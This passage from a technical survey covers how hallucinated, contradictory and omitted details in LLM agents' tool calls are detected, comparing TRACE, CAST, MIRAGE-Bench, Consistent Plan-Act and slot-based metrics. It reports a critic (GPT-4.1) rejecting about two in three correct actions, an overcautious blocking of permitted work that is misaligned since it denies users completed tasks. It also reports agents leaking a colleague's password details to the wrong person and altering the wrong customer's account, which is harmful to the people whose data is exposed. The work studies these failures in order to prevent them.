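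The check works less well when no tool supplies the fact. A customer-service agent may need to know that 20 May comes after 17 May, or that Denver is in the United States, and nobody would expect it to look these up. TRACE's scoring prompt is more lenient than the definition. It allows "reasonable inferences", such as inferring beer from a bottle when the query is about beer, and counts as hallucinations only specific, verifiable facts that the evidence lacks or contradicts. This makes the check more usable, but each judge has to decide what is reasonable.

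### How well the judges did on planted errors

To test the judges, Kim, Park and colleagues built Meta-GTA, a set of 761 trajectories based on GTA's reference solutions. Of these, 168 are correct and efficient, 171 contain unnecessary steps, 251 contain a hallucination and 171 contain a failed tool call from which the agent recovers. GPT-4o wrote the flawed versions. To create a hallucination, it changed one thought to misread or fabricate part of a tool's output, for example by calling a beer Heineken when the tool had returned "Magna", and made all later steps follow from the mistake. The team kept only trajectories that three models accepted as valid, and a person who inspected a sample agreed with the models 98.79% of the time.

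The table gives the percentage of steps each judge labelled correctly, first when it read the whole dialogue and then when it used the evidence bank.

| Judge | Whole dialogue | Evidence bank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| o3-mini | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6 | 93.8 |

The team says the bank helps because short structured records are easier for a judge to work with than a long dialogue. The two Llama models and Claude did better with the bank, which fits this explanation, but o3-mini did just as well without it.

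These percentages look less impressive next to a judge that answers "grounded" every time. GTA's reference solutions contain 557 tool calls for 229 queries, which comes to about 3.4 steps per query when the final answer is counted as a step. One planted error is therefore about 29% of the steps in a trajectory. Only 251 of the 761 trajectories contain an error, so about 10% of all steps are bad, and a judge that always answers "grounded" would score about 90%. On the 251 alone, it would score about 70%. These are rough estimates, since they assume that the altered trajectories are about as long as the originals.

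The 90% figure is the more likely comparison, because the team kept the correct trajectories in the set to catch false alarms. Given the whole dialogue, three of the five judges did no better than a judge that never flags an error. With the bank, Claude mislabelled 4.8% of steps. Even if all of those mistakes were missed errors, Claude still caught about half of the planted errors. It could have caught many more, but accuracy alone doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

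The labels may also penalise a judge for correct answers. Once a thought has replaced "Magna" with "Heineken", later thoughts that repeat "Heineken" are also ungrounded, since no tool output supports them. GPT-4o had instructions to mark the hallucination it added, and the later thoughts were meant to follow from it. If their labels stayed at 0, a judge lost points for correctly flagging them.

Meta-GTA also tests a fairly easy kind of error. In each planted case, a tool has just returned the right value and the thought gives a different one, so the judge can compare the two. When an agent invents a reservation number at the start of a task, the judge has no correct value to compare it with and has to notice that the number has no source. Meta-GTA contains no cases designed to test this.

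Kim, Park and colleagues also compared TRACE with PIPA, using sets of correct trajectories that differ only in the order of their calls. With Claude as the judge, TRACE's efficiency score, the share of stored evidence that the answer needed, averaged 98.7, where 100 is ideal. PIPA's state consistency score averaged 77.3 and varied much more with the order of the calls. The PIPA score fell when the agent had to handle several input files in parallel, apparently because a step that turned to the next file did not seem to follow from the step before. The comparison is partly unfair to PIPA, because state consistency was not designed to measure efficiency, but a consistency judge should still not have marked down correct trajectories.

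### What TRACE found in real agents

The team then ran nine agents on GTA and had four judges score them. The results use the reverse of H(T), so a higher number means more grounded steps.

| Agent | Grounded steps, mean of four judges | Lowest and highest judge | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.95–1.00 | 53% |
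| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.91–0.98 | 52% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.93 | 0.86–0.98 | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.81–0.98 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.83–0.96 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68–0.95 | 19% |

Mistral-7B has the best groundedness score because it tends to stop when it decides that it can't proceed, and so makes few claims. It almost never answers correctly. Kim, Park and colleagues report a high correlation between groundedness and accuracy. The correlation is about 0.76 for the other eight agents, but drops to about 0.27 when Mistral-7B is included. Groundedness scores should therefore appear alongside a measure of how much the agent attempted.

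GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly the same accuracy, but their rates of ungrounded steps are about 2%, 1% and 5% respectively. The team argues that a developer should treat these agents differently despite their similar accuracy. The gap between GPT-4.1 and o3-mini is too small to rely on, given how much the judges differ.

Claude labeled 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's steps as ungrounded, while Llama-3.3-70B labeled only 5%. On Meta-GTA, however, the two judges' scores were within a percentage point of each other. The judges apparently agree when a thought contradicts the output they are shown, but disagree about the less clear-cut claims that weak agents make. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each judge accepts as a reasonable inference. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a judge's accuracy on planted errors does not reliably predict how it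 will score a real agent.

### The argument check in CAST

Saeidi and colleagues designed CAST for τ-bench-style customer service, where a bad tool call can be impossible to undo. One of its judges assumes that the agent has chosen the right tool and checks the arguments of the proposed call. It accepts an argument only if its value appears word for word in the conversation so far, the company's rules or the tool descriptions. The judge's prompt rules out common sense, typical defaults and "obvious" values, and includes the instruction "When in doubt, treat an argument as hallucinated."

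The judge has no access to later observations, which can make a guessed value look sourced. If the agent passed C881 as the payment before looking up any certificates, a judge with the whole trajectory would find C881 in the next observation and might approve the call.

The prompt contradicts itself. Its list of permitted sources includes rules and tool descriptions, but a later instruction counts any argument as hallucinated unless it can be traced to a user message or a tool output. The list therefore allows a default that appears only in a tool's description, while the instruction counts it as hallucinated. The list also includes the agent's own earlier actions, so a guess from one call could serve as a source for the next. The stricter instruction helps in that case, because the guess never came from the user or a tool.

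Two other judges check whether the action breaks company policy and whether the agent picked the right tool. Helper models first shortlist the rules and tools that seem relevant, and a final judge approves the action only if all three checks pass. The policy and tool judges get a reference plan for the task, with instructions not to assume the customer has already mentioned its details. The argument judge does not get the plan, which could lead it to mistake the agent's correct guess for a value the customer had provided.

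### From labels to a trained critic

This panel of judges is too slow to run on every call, so Saeidi and colleagues use it to produce training data. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 shop tasks five times each, and the judges labelled every action and explained their reasons. The team trained two smaller models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to predict those reasons and labels from the information available to the agent at the time. The resulting critic reviews each proposed action before it runs and sends rejected ones back for revision. The team then trained new agents on successful trajectories produced with the critic's help.

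The small models did much better as critics for Qwen3-32B than a large model working from a prompt. The averages below cover the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench and the telecom and telehealth tasks of τ-Trait, which extends τ-bench with more varied customers.

| Critic | Average pass^1 | Average pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| CAST, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
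| CAST, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

GPT-4.1 made the agent worse by rejecting too many correct actions. Of all the actions it judged, it wrongly flagged 46.8% and correctly passed 24.0%, so it rejected about two in three correct actions. The 8B critic rejected about one in seven. GPT-4.1 used a short, general prompt, so the argument judge's strict wording can't explain its high rejection rate. But if the correctness labels came from the same panel that labelled the training data, the comparison favours the trained critics. The trained critics also detected hallucinations better than GPT-4.1, and when they flagged a faulty action, the agent corrected it in 82–88% of cases.

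The rise in pass^4 comes mostly from the two smallest sets of tasks. With the 8B critic, pass^4 rose from 16.7% to 27.8% on the 18 telecom tasks and from 6% to 25% on the 20 telehealth tasks. On the 114 shop tasks it rose from 8.2% to 13.0%, and on the 50 airline tasks it fell from 15.2% to 12.0%. The 4B agent, working without a critic, also did worse on airline tasks after being trained only on shop tasks. Its pass^4 fell from 24% to 12% on airline tasks, while on shop tasks it rose from 6.1% to 16.5%. None of these comparisons isolates the argument check, so the improvement could be due just as much to the policy and tool judges.

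Saeidi and colleagues also report a case that their critic got wrong. A customer wanted to change a grill in a pending order to match one from an earlier order. The agent swapped the two item numbers, asking the tool to replace the grill from the earlier order with the one in the pending order. The critic approved the call because both numbers appeared in the tool outputs, even though those outputs showed which grill belonged to which order. The tool rejected the call.

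### Derived values, defaults, guesses and probes

An evaluator can check an argument by matching its text against the earlier record, by testing it against the tool's schema, which lists the permitted types, formats and values, or by asking an LLM judge. The table applies each check to six cases. The verdicts follow from how the checks work, except the last judge verdict, which comes from the grill case.

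| Call | Is the argument grounded? | Exact text match | Type and schema check | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Next Friday" becomes 22 May | Only if today's date is on record and the phrase is clear | Fails | Passes | Depends on whether it has today's date |
| "Denver" becomes DEN | Yes, if common knowledge is allowed | Fails | Passes | Probably passes |
| The cabin is "economy", the tool's stated default | Yes, if tool descriptions count | Depends on whether descriptions count | Passes | Depends on its instructions |
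| The agent guesses C881 and is right | No | Fails | Passes | May pass if it has later outputs |
| The agent tries K4T9Z8 because "B" may be an "8" | As a hypothesis | Fails | Passes | Depends on whether it has the thought |
| Two item numbers are swapped | No | Passes | Passes | Passed in CAST |

**Dates.** On Wednesday 13 May, "next Friday" could mean the 15th or the 22nd. A schema check accepts both. A judge given today's date can rule out the 29th but has no basis for choosing between the other two, so the agent should ask the user. Format errors are easier to catch. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test set of agent failures, includes dates written as mm/dd/yyyy for a tool that requires mm-dd-yyyy. A schema check would catch this even though the date itself can be traced to a source. A text match would accept either format if the evaluator first converted all dates to the same one.

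Denver has one obvious airport code, but London has several airports, so an agent that turns "London" into LHR makes a choice that the traveller did not. CAST's rule would reject both calls, which is useful for London but too strict for Denver. If the agent first calls a tool that lists airports by city, DEN has a source and there is no dispute about whether the agent invented it, but this requires an extra call.

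CAST's materials are inconsistent about whether an agent may fill in a default value. The prompt for its agents includes a worked example in which a customer asks for the weather in San Francisco and the agent selects Fahrenheit. The tool's description says to infer the unit from the user's location, but the argument judge forbids inferred and obvious values. Both "Fahrenheit" and "celsius" appear word for word in the tool description, so a text match would approve either. Whether a default is harmless depends on the tool. Leaving the cabin at economy narrows the results of a search, but in a booking it commits the traveller to that cabin.

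**Lucky guesses.** If the agent passes C881 before it has looked up any certificates, the call is ungrounded even if C881 is the traveller's certificate. The task succeeds, but the agent may charge someone else the next time it guesses. Once a tool has returned C881, later uses are grounded, but the first is still a guess.

**Probes.** Suppose the traveller dictated the reservation number by phone and the agent writes, "The last character may be an 8; try K4T9Z8." The agent derived this value from what the traveller said and presents it as a guess, but a strict text match would reject it, as it would the John Doe lookup. An evaluator could reasonably accept a probe if the agent identifies it as one in its thought, the value comes from the record, and the tool only reads data. The lookup can still expose another customer's details, so the agent should confirm that the booking belongs to the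 traveller before quoting from it.

A text match costs almost nothing and passes values copied straight from the record, so an evaluator can save money by running it first and sending only the unmatched arguments to a judge. But swapped values also appear in the record, so they would pass the match and never reach the judge. To catch them, the program has to compare fields and confirm that the item number came from the pending order, not merely that it appears somewhere in the record.

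### Checking a call before it runs

When a tool call changes a database, its arguments have to be checked before it runs, as they are with CAST's critic. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) uses a verifier to check whether the arguments match the user's intent and the tool's schema, but the verifier receives the result of the call, so the tool has already run. That is soon enough for a search, but of limited use for a refund that has already been paid.

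Some checks before a call don't require a model's judgment. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a contract to each tool. Before the call, a precondition such as exists(location) must hold. Afterwards, the output must meet further conditions before the system updates its state. In one example, a weather tool returns a temperature but no humidity, so the output fails its check. The system leaves its state unchanged and tries another tool. A similar rule for an evidence bank would keep malformed outputs from becoming evidence for later thoughts, but it would not establish where the location came from.

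*StateMirror* (2026) does something similar for coding agents. It extracts the assumptions in a proposed command, such as that a program, test or file exists, and compares them with the current state of the system. In one case, an agent calls a search tool with 100 where the file name should go. StateMirror finds that no file called 100 exists and identifies the call as a hallucination before it runs.

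This kind of check compares the argument with what actually exists, rather than comparing the agent's steps with the record as TRACE and CAST do. An invented file name therefore passes if a file of that name happens to exist, and the invented booking number H7M2QD would pass if a stranger had booked under it.

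## Contradictions of earlier facts, and how they differ from legitimate updates

An agent can take a value from a good source and still be wrong to use it. In the flight change, the traveller asks to pay with a certificate, and the agent finds one, C881. Suppose the agent opens the traveller's profile, which lists a Visa card, and charges the card. The card is real, so the call passes a check for invented values. But the traveller chose the certificate, and nothing has happened since to change that choice.

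A step contradicts the record if it conflicts with an established fact and nothing new justifies the change. The conflict may be a value, a claim such as "there is no certificate on file", or an action such as changing the flight after the traveller said to wait.

If the traveller writes "Actually, keep the certificate and use my Visa" just before the booking, charging the Visa becomes correct and charging C881 would be the contradiction. The call to charge the Visa is the same in both cases, so a checker can tell them apart only by looking at what happened between the choice and the charge. A tool result can also justify a change. If the lookup shows that C881 has expired, the agent is right to drop it, but it should still ask before charging a card.

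### Keeping track of which facts are in force

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a benchmark for changing requests, represents what the user wants as a set of goals, G, with three possible edits. Add puts a goal into the set, Delete removes one, and Replace swaps an old goal g for a new one g′:

Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

An agent fails if it pursues a goal that the user has withdrawn or replaced. The benchmark includes a withdrawn goal only if pursuing it would change the task's final grade.

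Facts from tools need similar treatment, and comparing their wording is not enough. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that runs on port 8000 and, after a migration, on port 8080. The statements of the old and new port are almost identical, so a similarity score can't distinguish a correction from a repetition. In the paper's experiments, no similarity threshold separated the two with a precision above 0.67. The proposed solution is to store each fact under its subject and relation, here the service and its port, so that a new value replaces the old one.

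Letting the newest entry replace earlier ones is risky if the agent's own statements count as facts. If the agent writes "pay by card" for no reason, that mistake replaces the fact it contradicts. A checker therefore has to know who set each value and whether they had the authority to change it.

*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsMem, a memory system for household robots that stores each fact's entity, attribute, value, source and time. It separates what the robot saw from what someone told it, and it keeps old values. In one example, a man called Bob sets his coffee timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 07:00, his weekday routine. Someone later asks for both times. A checker needs old values too, because an agent that says "you first asked to use the certificate" isn't contradicting anything.

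ObsMem also labels each belief as fresh, stale, uncertain or contradicted. A belief becomes stale if an event the robot did not see could have changed the fact. Fares go stale in the same way, so if a second search returns $310 for a flight that cost $285 ten minutes earlier, the agent should use the new fare.

### Facts in force over four turns

Suppose the traveller makes the original request in turn 1. In turn 2 they write, "Save the certificate and charge my Visa." In turn 3 they write, "If flight 212 has no aisle seat, I'll pay up to $150 extra for the other flight." The agent checks and finds an aisle seat on flight 212. In turn 4 the traveller writes, "Good, book 212. And drop the bag."

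| Fact | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 | Source of the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New date | 20 May | 20 May | 20 May | 20 May | Traveller, turn 1 |
| Payment | Certificate C881 | Visa | Visa | Visa | Traveller, turn 2 |
| Limit on extra cost | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | Traveller, turn 1 |
| Aisle seat on flight 212 | Unknown | Unknown | Available | Available | Seat search, turn 3 |
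| Checked bags | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Traveller, turn 4 |

In turn 4, the agent should book flight 212 with no bag and charge $75 to the Visa. Charging certificate C881 would contradict the turn 2 message, even though C881 was correct in turn 1. The checker has to compare each step with the facts in force at that step. If it used only the facts in force after turn 4, it would wrongly mark the agent's turn 1 thought about the certificate as an error.

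The $150 limit never takes effect, because flight 212 has an aisle seat. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes conditional changes like this one, where the old value still applies unless the user's condition holds. A judge that simply applied the latest amount, $150, would wrongly accept flight 348, which costs $130 extra.

One change can also invalidate other facts. If the traveller moves the trip to 21 May, the agent can no longer rely on the flight, fare or seat it found for the 20th. *STALE* (2026), which tests assistants on 400 scenarios with outdated memories, reports that models have particular difficulty with these indirect changes. It also reports that a model may identify a memory as out of date and still fail to apply the new value.

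If the agent has already charged the certificate when the traveller switches to the Visa, it must reverse the charge as well as update the record. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) includes such cases but instructs its simulated users to ask for the clean-up, so it doesn't test whether an agent would think of it unprompted. Simulated users can also introduce errors into the record, so *ToolTurns* (2026) lets them change their minds but forbids them to misreport what a tool returned.

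### When the user and the database disagree

Suppose the traveller writes, "I have two bags on this booking," and the database lists one. If the traveller means that they want two bags, that is their decision. If they are describing the booking, the database is better evidence, although it could be out of date. The agent should point out the difference and ask what they meant. A checker should accept that question and fail a step that picks one number without mentioning the difference.

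*KC-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a database listed a valid phone number and an old one labeled "Not in Use". Some models correctly concluded that the old number had expired. When the simulated user insisted on it, models including GPT-5.1 reversed that conclusion and passed the number to a tool. Users can change a request just by saying so, but this user's insistence was not evidence that the old number worked.

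*MemToC* (2026) compares models' own knowledge with tool outputs and notes that a tool may return old data or data about the wrong entity. An agent that always trusts its tools can therefore still be wrong. To tell useful trust from harmful trust, an evaluator has to know which source was right as well as which one the agent followed.

Agents have no common rule for such conflicts. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts between users' stored preferences and developers' written procedures in 1,383 scored runs. Depending on the model and the type of conflict, agents followed the procedure in 28% to 97% of the runs with a clear outcome. The 28% figure came from GPT-OSS-20B, which usually declined to act when the procedure required an irreversible action that the user had forbidden.

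*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a stricter rule for actions such as cancelling a booking. The agent may act only if, for each claim the action depends on, a tool output confirms it, the user has settled it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. One such claim is that a name belongs to only one customer. In a retail benchmark, the experimenters added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned that customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The account data came from a real source, and the visible record did not necessarily contain a conflict. When the lookup also checked the street, task completion stayed close to its level without the second customer.

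### MIRAGE-Bench and its three kinds of unfaithfulness

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests agents at points where they are likely to ignore what they have been told or shown. It defines an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions (such as acting on a wish the user never expressed), the interaction history (such as ignoring an earlier error message) or the current observation (such as clicking a button that isn't on the page).

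Separating the history from the current observation helps a checker catch when an agent has missed an update. If an agent relies on an old page after a new one has replaced it, its action agrees with the history but conflicts with what is now on the screen.

MIRAGE-Bench treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. An agent can also go wrong because it doesn't know the software, plans badly or has lost part of the history from its context. But the subset claim is too strong, because an agent can make up the certificate number and happen to get it right.

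The team looked for recurring traps in six existing test environments, including τ-bench, and sorted them into six risk settings. They ran each agent until it reached a trap, then froze the trajectory just before the risky decision, at a point where the agent had enough information to decide correctly. Every tested model then received the same frozen input and produced one thought and one action. To get more cases, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite parts of some inputs, such as a colleague's question.

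Freezing the trajectory makes the test repeatable, but it also prevents the agent from recovering from a mistake, so an agent that would notice its mistake one step later gets the same score as one that never would.

### How the judge scores an action

The judge, also o4-mini, scores an action 2 if it is faithful, 1 if incomplete and 0 if hallucinated. An incomplete action neither falls for the trap nor clearly deals with it. For example, the agent might scroll further down for a field that does not exist. Each risk setting has its own prompt that describes the trap to the judge, which makes the task easier than in PIPA, where the judge has to find any error without a hint.

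Even so, agreement with people was moderate. On 160 samples, o4-mini gave the same score as the human annotators 75.6% of the time. It caught 78.9% of the hallucinated actions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 89.5%. When the team ran o4-mini twice more with more randomness, it matched its earlier scores in 85% and 82% of cases. The team considers this reliable, but differences of a few points between agents could easily come from the judge.

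The table shows the percentage of hallucinated actions for four of the thirteen models. All are 2025 models or older.

| Risk setting | The trap | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something the agent can't know | 32 | 37 | 33 | 41 |
| Unexpected transition | The last action had no effect | 39 | 21 | 27 | 46 |
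| Unachievable goal | The task refers to something that doesn't exist | 59 | 46 | 41 | 41 |
| Ill-specified instructions | A bug report gives a plausible but wrong cause | 35 | 20 | 34 | 33 |
| Flawed history: repetition | The agent has repeated a useless action | 35 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Flawed history: error | Test output shows that the agent's fix failed | 31 | 19 | 33 | 24 |
| Pop-up | An advert or update notice appears | 0 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
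| Overall | | 34 | 29 | 31 | 32 |

The open model Qwen2.5-32B did about as well as the three proprietary ones. Across all thirteen models, the overall hallucination rate ranged from 26% to 44%. These rates were measured only at moments chosen because agents tend to fail there, so they do not show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model acted faithfully. DeepSeek-reasoner hallucinated in only 5% of the cases with a misleading bug report, but its average score there was 0.518 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. If that scale is simply the judge's score divided by two, about 86% of its actions were incomplete and only 9% clearly faithful. (Its results are also partial, because some inputs were too long for it.)

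### A password sent to the wrong person

In one MIRAGE-Bench case, an agent has to tell two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about problems with their passwords. It writes to Mike and then tries to open its chat with Mark, but it gets the click command wrong, so the page still shows Mike's chat. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's password details to Mike.

The click was an error made because the agent didn't know how to use the interface, but the message was a hallucination, because the page showed that the chat was still with Mike. If Mike replies after the leak with a new password, the agent may still think it is talking to Mark and set the same password for both of them.

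The agent's plan is coherent throughout: write to Mike, open Mark's chat, write to Mark. A judge that can't see the page the agent saw could easily approve every step.

The team created similar cases by replacing the page shown after an attempted switch with the page shown before it. An agent scores 2 if it notices that the switch failed and tries again, and 0 if it carries on as if it had worked.

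### Is repeating a step a contradiction?

Zhang and colleagues list redoing a completed step as unfaithfulness to the interaction history, but their repetition test uses snapshots in which an agent has already repeated an ineffective action three or six times. In the example they print, the agent keeps clicking a button that does not exist, so it is not redoing a completed step.

The example does contain a contradiction. The agent clicks the same button to reach page 2 of an order list, then to go back to page 1, then to reach page 2 again. Nothing in the history suggests that this button leads to either page.

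An agent that repeats a completed step, such as looking up the traveller's booking twice, wastes a call but makes no false claim. TRACE counts this under efficiency, separately from groundedness. The second lookup may be useful if someone could have changed the booking in the meantime. But if the agent writes, "I haven't looked up the booking yet," it contradicts its earlier step. Repeating change_flight is more serious, because the agent is acting as if the change still has to be made, and the second call could charge the traveller again.

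The benchmark's scoring rules show why the action alone doesn't settle the question. After a failed switch between chats, an agent that notices the failure and deliberately tries the same click again scores 2. In the repetition test, an agent must acknowledge the repetition and try something different to score 2, and the rules don't cover an agent that knowingly tries the same click once more. A better test is whether the repeated step depends on a belief that the record has already shown to be false, because repetition that doesn't is at most wasteful.

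### Consistent Plan-Act

When time has passed between two conflicting statements, it is hard to tell whether something justified the change. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two statements about the same observation. Nothing can have changed between them, so if they conflict, at least one is wrong.

The system uses a planner model to set a short-term goal and an actor model to choose the actions to reach it. Each model also fills in a form describing the current observation. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the form records how many boxes and targets there are, how many boxes are on targets, and what is in the four cells around the player. Neither model can read the other's form before completing its own.

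A program compares the forms when one model hands over to the other. If F is the set of fields and v[f] is the value a model gives for field f, the mismatch is

d = 1 if v_planner[f] ≠ v_actor[f] for any f in F, and 0 otherwise.

This restores the field-by-field comparison that free-text thoughts made impossible, and it needs neither a judge nor the correct answer. If the forms conflict, the system pauses all actions and gives both models the disputed fields and both sets of values, without indicating which is right. The actor responds first, then the planner, and they continue until the forms match or three rounds have passed.

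In one puzzle, the planner reports a box directly above the player, but the actor reports empty floor there. Without the check, the actor moves up and pushes the box against a wall. With the check, the actor looks again, cancels the move and goes around to the left of the box.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs on Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. "Alone" means the planner's model does the whole task by itself, following the ReAct pattern.

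| Planner and actor | Sokoban: no check | Sokoban: check | Sokoban: alone | MiniGrid: no check | MiniGrid: check | MiniGrid: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-5, Sonnet-5 | 84.2 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra | 75.1 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 | 57.7 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 15.7 | 22.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

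The check helped in seven of the eight comparisons. But the stronger model alone did at least as well as the pair in every case except GPT-5.6 on Sokoban, so much of the gain comes from fixing a problem created by splitting the work. When GPT-5.6-sol played both roles with the check, it did better than it did as a single agent, succeeding in 92.1% of Sokoban runs (compared with 83.8%) and 62.6% of MiniGrid runs (compared with 54.5%).

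Li and colleagues also varied what happened after a conflict. With GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra on MiniGrid, a request to review that did not name the disputed fields resolved 87% of disagreements and raised the success rate from 38.6% to 45.7%. The full method resolved 96% and reached 54.4%. Letting only the actor reconsider resolved 32%, but its success rate was 46.8%, about the same as with the unspecific request, so more agreement does not reliably mean more success.

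One reason is that two models can agree on something false. The team also trained smaller models on examples of such discussions and compared their forms with the actual state of the game. On Sokoban, discussion reduced disagreement by 4 to 8 percentage points, but in between a fifth and just over a third of that reduction, the models agreed on a wrong answer.

The benefit may be smaller for agents that work with text. Two copies of GPT-5.6-sol disagreed at 41.6% of handovers when they read screenshots of the games, but at 2.5% when they read the same information as text. A customer-service agent usually gets its tool outputs as text, so it has fewer chances to misread them. Its harder problem is knowing which of several correctly read values still applies, but the Consistent Plan-Act forms describe only the current observation.

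## Omitted details: dropped constraints, missing arguments and calls made too early

Suppose the agent calls change_flight with the right reservation, flight, date, certificate and amount, but leaves out the traveller's checked bag. Every value in the call has a good source and none conflicts with the record, so the call passes the checks for invented and contradicted values. A checker can catch the mistake only if it has information showing that the call should include the bag.

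This makes omissions harder to judge than wrong values. The checker can look up a value that is present, but to find an omission it must first work out what a complete call would contain, using the traveller's messages, the tool's description and earlier outputs. Most of what a step leaves out is also irrelevant to it, and PIPA's rule against missing critical details leaves the judge to decide which details are critical.

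### Four kinds of omission

| Omission | In the flight change | What the checker needs | A harmless gap that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten constraint | The booking has no bag | The requests still in force | A flight search has no bag, because the results are the same either way |
| Missing required argument | The booking has no payment | The tool's schema | The argument is optional and its default matches the request |
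| Call made too early | The traveller says "later that week" and the agent books 20 May | The point at which each value became known | The agent searches the whole week, which needs no exact date |
| Partly read result | The lookup says C881 is for new bookings only, but the agent notes just its $120 value | The full tool output | The agent ignores the date on which the airline issued C881 |

Some omitted details are not needed until a later step. For example, the payment method is irrelevant to a search but essential to the booking, so a checker has to know when each detail is needed.

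A program can find some omissions without a judge. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) uses execution logs to distinguish calls with the wrong number of inputs from calls that use a value before it has been established. Forgotten constraints and partly read results are harder to find because the call is valid.

### Scoring the request as a form

One exact method, used in dialogue state tracking, scores the agent by comparing the slots (fields) in its form with those in a correct copy after each turn. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual scores and proposes another.

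- **Joint goal accuracy** gives a turn 1 if every slot is right and 0 otherwise.
- **Slot accuracy** is (T − M − W)/T. T is the number of slots on the form, M is the number the agent should have filled but left empty or got wrong, and W is the number it filled that should be empty.
- **Relative slot accuracy** replaces T with the number of slots filled in either copy.

Suppose the airline's form has 20 slots, including seats, meals and pets. The traveller's first message fills five of them (reservation, date, bags, payment and spending limit), and the second adds the flight. The table averages each score over the two turns.

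| Agent's record | Joint goal accuracy | Slot accuracy | Relative slot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete in both turns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bag missing in turn 2 only | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Bag missing in both turns | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Nothing recorded in either turn | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Slot accuracy is too generous, because an agent that records nothing still gets credit for every slot that should be empty. Joint goal accuracy is harsh, because after one early omission every later turn also counts as wrong. On a standard set of 999 dialogues, the tracking system studied most closely by Kim, Yoon and colleagues scored 0.97 on slot accuracy and 0.52 on joint goal accuracy. Its form was wrong at the end of 642 dialogues, and the first error usually came near the start.

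None of these scores measures omissions alone, since M also counts wrong values. *ASSIST* (2022) adds joint turn accuracy, which covers only the slots that the user mentions in the current turn. This metric would catch an agent that never noted the bag, but not one that noted it and later dropped that detail, because the traveller mentions the bag only once.

The same scores can be used for tool calls. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) reports joint goal accuracy of 0.72 to 0.90 for six language models. One model had an argument accuracy of 0.96 but a joint goal accuracy of 0.90.

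### Checklists of requirements

Requests such as "Don't change anything until I confirm" don't easily fit a slot, because they restrict when the agent may act. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) points out that dialogue systems have tracked users' goals as values to fill in, not as obligations.

The evaluator can keep a checklist of each requirement, when it took effect and which actions it applies to. In the flight change, the date applies to the search and the booking, the $100 limit applies to offers and the booking, and the bag and payment method apply only to the booking. A search with the right date therefore meets the one requirement that applies to it, while a booking that omits only the bag meets three out of four.

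*AdaPlanBench* (2026) keeps a list of every constraint disclosed so far and, in one condition, adds it to the agent's input at each turn. An evaluator could give the same list to a judge.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used checklists to score how well models followed constraints in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The constraints concerned the form of the answer, such as avoiding pronouns. A judge checked each active constraint separately, and a response passed only if it met them all. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell between the first and last turns by 26% with one constraint, by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when three were added one at a time.

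The 63% figure is partly due to the harder test, since those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But once the third constraint arrived, models did worse than when they received all three at the start.

In a test on answers written to satisfy a constraint, the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of them. If such errors are independent, a response that meets three constraints passes all three checks only about 69% of the time. Long checklists therefore need an accurate judge, or it will often fail agents that met every constraint.

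A checklist should include prohibitions as well as required content. In one debugging session in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 had to include an incident number and avoid bullet points. By turn 13 it included the number in every response but used bullet points in 63% of them. (In that title, an "omission constraint" is a ban on doing something.)

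### Requests that arrive in pieces

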